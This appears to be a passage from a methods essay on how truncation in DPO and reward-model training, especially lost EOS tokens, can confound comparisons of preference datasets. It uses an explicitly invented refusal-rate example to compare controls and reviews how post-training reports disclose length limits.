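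*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) acknowledges the same risk in its comparison of verifiers, the models that scored responses during training. On legal and financial questions, the average response grew from roughly 2,000 to 4,900 tokens. The share of responses that reached the length limit varied, so the paper warns that the limit may have affected verifiers differently.

### Two datasets under one limit

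Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two preference datasets makes a model refuse more harmful requests. Each has 10,000 pairs, but one has longer responses. The researcher trains the same model on each with DPO, sets a limit of 1,024 tokens and keeps the start of long rows. The model trained on the short dataset refuses 70% of harmful test requests, and the one trained on the long dataset refuses 57%. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

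Truncation, rather than the content of the responses, may explain why a model trained on the long dataset appears less cautious. The length limit removes the EOS token from at least one response in 30% of the long dataset's pairs, compared with 5% in the short one. In many of those pairs, the preferred response is a detailed answer to a harmless question and the rejected one is a brief, unnecessary refusal, so only the refusal keeps its EOS token. DPO then makes the model less likely to stop after a refusal. Faced with a harmful request, the model may write "I can't help with that", fail to stop, and go on to help. A classifier that reads the whole response would count this as compliance.

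Let Δ be the difference in refusal rate that the preferences themselves cause, and let t be the share of pairs with a missing ending. If each percentage point of such pairs changes the refusal rate by γ points, the observed difference is

$$\Delta + \gamma\,(t_{\text{long}} - t_{\text{short}}) = \Delta + 25\,\gamma = -13$$

The two training runs give one equation with two unknowns. The preferences account for all 13 points if γ is 0, but only 3 if γ is −0.4. If γ is −0.6, Δ is +2, which means the preferences in the long dataset make the model refuse slightly more. Even the sign of γ is uncertain, since Qi and colleagues found that halving the length of both responses in a pair did not harm DPO.

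The researcher can start by reading the test responses. If many responses from the second model begin with a refusal and then continue, the missing endings are a likely cause. To estimate how much the missing endings matter, the researcher has to change the data or the limit.

### Comparing the controls

| Control | Pairs per dataset | Missing endings, short and long dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 5% and 30% |
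| Raise the limit to 4,096 | 10,000 | 0% and 0% |
| Drop overlong pairs | 7,000 | 0% and 0% |
| Match the truncation rates | 7,368 | 5% and 5% |
| Cross dataset with limit | 10,000, used twice | 5% and 30%, then 0% and 0% |

**Raising the limit** keeps all the data. The main constraint is memory, which depends on the longest rows, whereas computing time depends more on the average row. *Deep-Reporter* (2026) trained with DPO at a limit of 20,480 tokens on pairs that averaged 6,946, and memory use peaked at 73.2 GiB per processor. Reward models can need less additional memory when the limit is raised. *SWE-RM* (2025), which scores the work of programming agents, performed substantially better with a limit of 256,000 tokens than with 32,000, and used only about twice as much memory.

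A higher limit also changes the training. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) repeated its DPO experiments in mathematics at 4,096 tokens instead of 2,048. Models trained with DPO alone got worse, while most of those that had supervised fine-tuning first stayed about the same, possibly because longer responses can produce larger DPO margins and therefore need a different β or learning rate. In the two-dataset experiment, the higher limit adds far more text to the long dataset, so a β that suited both arms at 1,024 tokens may now suit only one. The researcher should retune β and the learning rate after raising the limit.

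**Dropping overlong pairs** needs no extra computing, but it changes the mix of topics in the datasets. It leaves 7,000 pairs in the long dataset and 9,500 in the short one, so the researcher would take a random 7,000 from the short one to match. Suppose 2,000 of the long dataset's pairs concern medical questions and 1,200 of those are too long. Dropping them cuts the medical share from 20% to 11%. The dropped pairs also include many in which a detailed answer beat a refusal, so the experiment would overstate how much caution models learn from the long dataset.

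**Matching the truncation rates** keeps some of the long pairs. To bring the long dataset down to 5%, the researcher keeps its 7,000 intact pairs and a random 368 of the 3,000 truncated ones, then draws a sample of the same size from the short dataset. This has the same bias as dropping pairs, but slightly weaker. The researcher can instead lower the limit for the short dataset until 30% of its pairs are truncated. This keeps every pair, but truncates more of them and gives the arms different limits.

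In either case, the two models' rates of missing endings have to match separately for preferred and rejected responses, because missing endings in preferred responses push a model in the opposite direction from missing endings in rejected ones.

**Crossing dataset with limit** means training on both datasets at both limits. The refusal rates might be:

| | Limit 1,024 | Limit 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
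| Short dataset | 70% | 72% |
| Long dataset | 57% | 69% |

The gap between the datasets is 13 points at the low limit and 3 at the high one, so 10 points depend on the limit. Of the four designs, only this one measures how much the limit matters, but it also needs the most runs. The 10 points are the difference between two gaps, which is noisier than a single gap, so detecting an effect of a given size takes twice as many runs per cell. There are also twice as many cells, so the design needs four times as many runs as a simple comparison. If refusal rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, detecting a 5-point effect takes about 48 runs instead of 12.

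The high limit restores both the missing text and the missing EOS tokens, so the two-by-two design cannot separate their effects. A third format could do so by keeping the full text but deleting the EOS token from exactly those responses that lost it at 1,024 tokens. If refusals on the long dataset again fall from 69% to about 57%, the missing EOS tokens caused the drop.

Raising the limit and retuning is usually the best first choice, and the full crossed design is best kept for results that depend on a small gap. Sometimes it is enough to count the responses that reach the limit. *QLPO* (2026), a method for shortening a model's reasoning, had to rule out that its responses were shorter only because the limit cut them off. At most 0.1% of responses reached the limit of 32,000 tokens. Even if each of those had continued for another 32,000 tokens, the average length would have risen by at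 most 32.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* used a looser rule, setting its limit so that fewer than 10% of rollouts exceeded it at the start of training. This keeps the problem small, but 9% of one model's responses could still exceed the limit compared with 1% of another's, and these shares change as training continues.

### A record to publish

A short record would let readers of the two-dataset experiment find the problem themselves. Here it is for the original runs, before any control:

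| Item | Short dataset | Long dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Library versions | TRL 1.0.0, Transformers 5.0.0 | same |
| Template text | published in full as a file | same |
| Special tokens | padding 0, BOS 1, EOS 2, user 3, assistant 4 | same |
| Padding side | right in training, left in test sampling | same |
| Length limit and rule | 1,024 for prompt and response together; keep the start | same |
| Only the preferred response lost its ending | 2% | 21% |
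| Only the rejected response lost its ending | 2% | 5% |
| Both lost their endings | 1% | 4% |
| Test responses cut at 512 tokens | 1% | 8% |
| Rule for missing EOS tokens | none added in training; cut test responses judged as they are | same |
| Loss divisor | log-probabilities summed over tokens, loss averaged over pairs | same |
| Hash of the token numbers | begins 7d1f | begins c40a |

Apart from the hashes, the arms differ only in the shares of truncated responses. A rule that always prefers the response without an EOS token, and guesses when both or neither have one, would be right for 58% of pairs in the long dataset and 50% in the short one. A record that gave only the settings would have made the arms look identical.

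The hash is a short fingerprint of the data that changes if any token changes. The program should compute it after truncation and before padding, with the loss masks included, so that it covers what the model trains on but doesn't depend on the batch size. Two researchers with the same hash have the same data. Different hashes don't show where the data differs, so it is better to publish the token IDs as well. At an average of 800 tokens per row, the 20,000 rows of one dataset take up about 64 megabytes. Anyone with the tokenizer can turn the IDs back into text, so the IDs for private or licensed data need the same protection as the text.

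Library versions matter because defaults change. Hugging Face, for example, changed the default truncation rule in its DPO program. Old code may also stop running. When Huang and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's 2019 project on learning from preferences, the original code ran only on a machine with eight processors of a particular model and memory size. Part of OpenAI's data was corrupted or lost, so Huang's team had to use similar datasets instead. A published copy of the token IDs would have preserved the inputs.

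### What open reports disclose

Open post-training reports usually give the settings but not how much of the data those settings changed. *Tulu 3* (2024), on an openly documented family of chat models, prints its chat template and gives a limit of 2,048 tokens for both DPO and the reward model. It also explains that the reward is read at the EOS token and that rollouts without one receive −10. *Olmo 3* gives the formula for its DPO loss, which divides by response length, and explains that documents were packed together rather than padded in supervised fine-tuning. Its DPO limit was 16,000 tokens for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and 8,000 for the 32-billion one, so any comparison of the two sizes is confounded by the difference in limits.

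The tables of DPO settings in these two reports and in *Deep-Reporter* each list the maximum length, but not which end the program cuts or what share of pairs it affects. Mahadik and colleagues describe the truncation rule more fully in their appendix, which names the mode, explains what it does to prompts and responses, and lists the filters applied to the data. The appendix does not give the share of pairs over the limit, which a reader would need to judge whether the difference in limits mattered.

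Reward models show a similar pattern. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports training on 26 million pairs with a limit of 16,000 tokens, which it says covers "the majority" of samples. That could mean anything from 51% to 99.9%, and if even 1% of the pairs exceeded the limit, that would be 260,000 pairs.

The short model card for *intern vl 2.5 reward*, a reward model that judges answers about images, is unusually exact. It gives the hashes of the base model and test data revisions and specifies that the score comes from the last non-padding token. Its test script also counts ties, which can reveal pairs that truncation has made identical.

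Reinforcement learning papers more readily report the share of answers cut off by the length limit, perhaps because training programs often log it. *Expanding Reasoning Potential in Foundation Model by Learning Diverse Chains of Thought* (2025) reports that, after reinforcement learning, the limit cut off 44.7%, 2.2% and 5.8% of answers on the AIME 2025 mathematics test for models trained on three different datasets. Unfinished answers could therefore account for much of any gap in accuracy between the models.

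The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) shows why the share of truncated responses matters. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, about 40% of responses were cut off at the start of training. Overall accuracy then rose, but accuracy among finished responses fell sharply for the first 100 steps. The early improvement came from finishing more responses, not from better reasoning. For example, if the share of finished responses rises from 60% to 90% while their accuracy falls from 60% to 50%, overall accuracy still rises from 36% to 45%.

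Conference checklists leave authors to decide most of what they report about formatting. The 2025 checklist for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, covers the training details needed to understand the results, such as data splits, hyperparameters and the optimizer. A careful author would report the length limit because it is a hyperparameter. The checklist has no question about the share of preference pairs that the limit damages, and an author could leave it out because it isn't a hyperparameter.

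### Is a full record worth the trouble?

A reasonable objection to asking for all this is that most formatting choices make little difference when the code is correct, as with the padding layouts that Huang and colleagues compared. When the Tülu developers processed preferred and rejected responses separately instead of together, and stored the reference model's log-probabilities in advance, training losses were nearly identical. They also tested five chat templates in supervised fine-tuning. Average scores ranged from 51.6 to 53.0, and the best four were within 0.4 points of each other. A different random seed changed the average by up to 0.3 points for their 8-billion-parameter model and 2.6 for the 70-billion one. A long list of harmless settings could make the few that matter hard to find, and anyone who needs the details can read the released code.

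Readers can't tell from the settings reported in a paper whether those settings were harmful. "Maximum length 1,024" could describe a limit that damaged 0.1% of the pairs or 30%. The Tülu team noticed a performance gap between models trained with its own code and models trained elsewhere, and traced most of it to how the software averaged the loss. Released code isn't enough to identify harmful settings either, because its behaviour depends on the installed software versions and the share of truncated pairs depends on the data.

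Disclosing a confound does not remove it. Mahadik and colleagues published both length limits, but their comparison still can't separate the effects of the limits from those of the preferences. Publishing the limits does let other researchers see the problem and know which runs to repeat.

A script can generate almost all of the formatting record from the prepared data and the installed software. If the experiment's arms use the same settings and truncation affects almost no pairs in any arm, one sentence in the paper is enough, and the rest of the record can go in a file with the code. If the share of truncated pairs differs between arms by several percentage points, the figures for each arm belong next to the main result.
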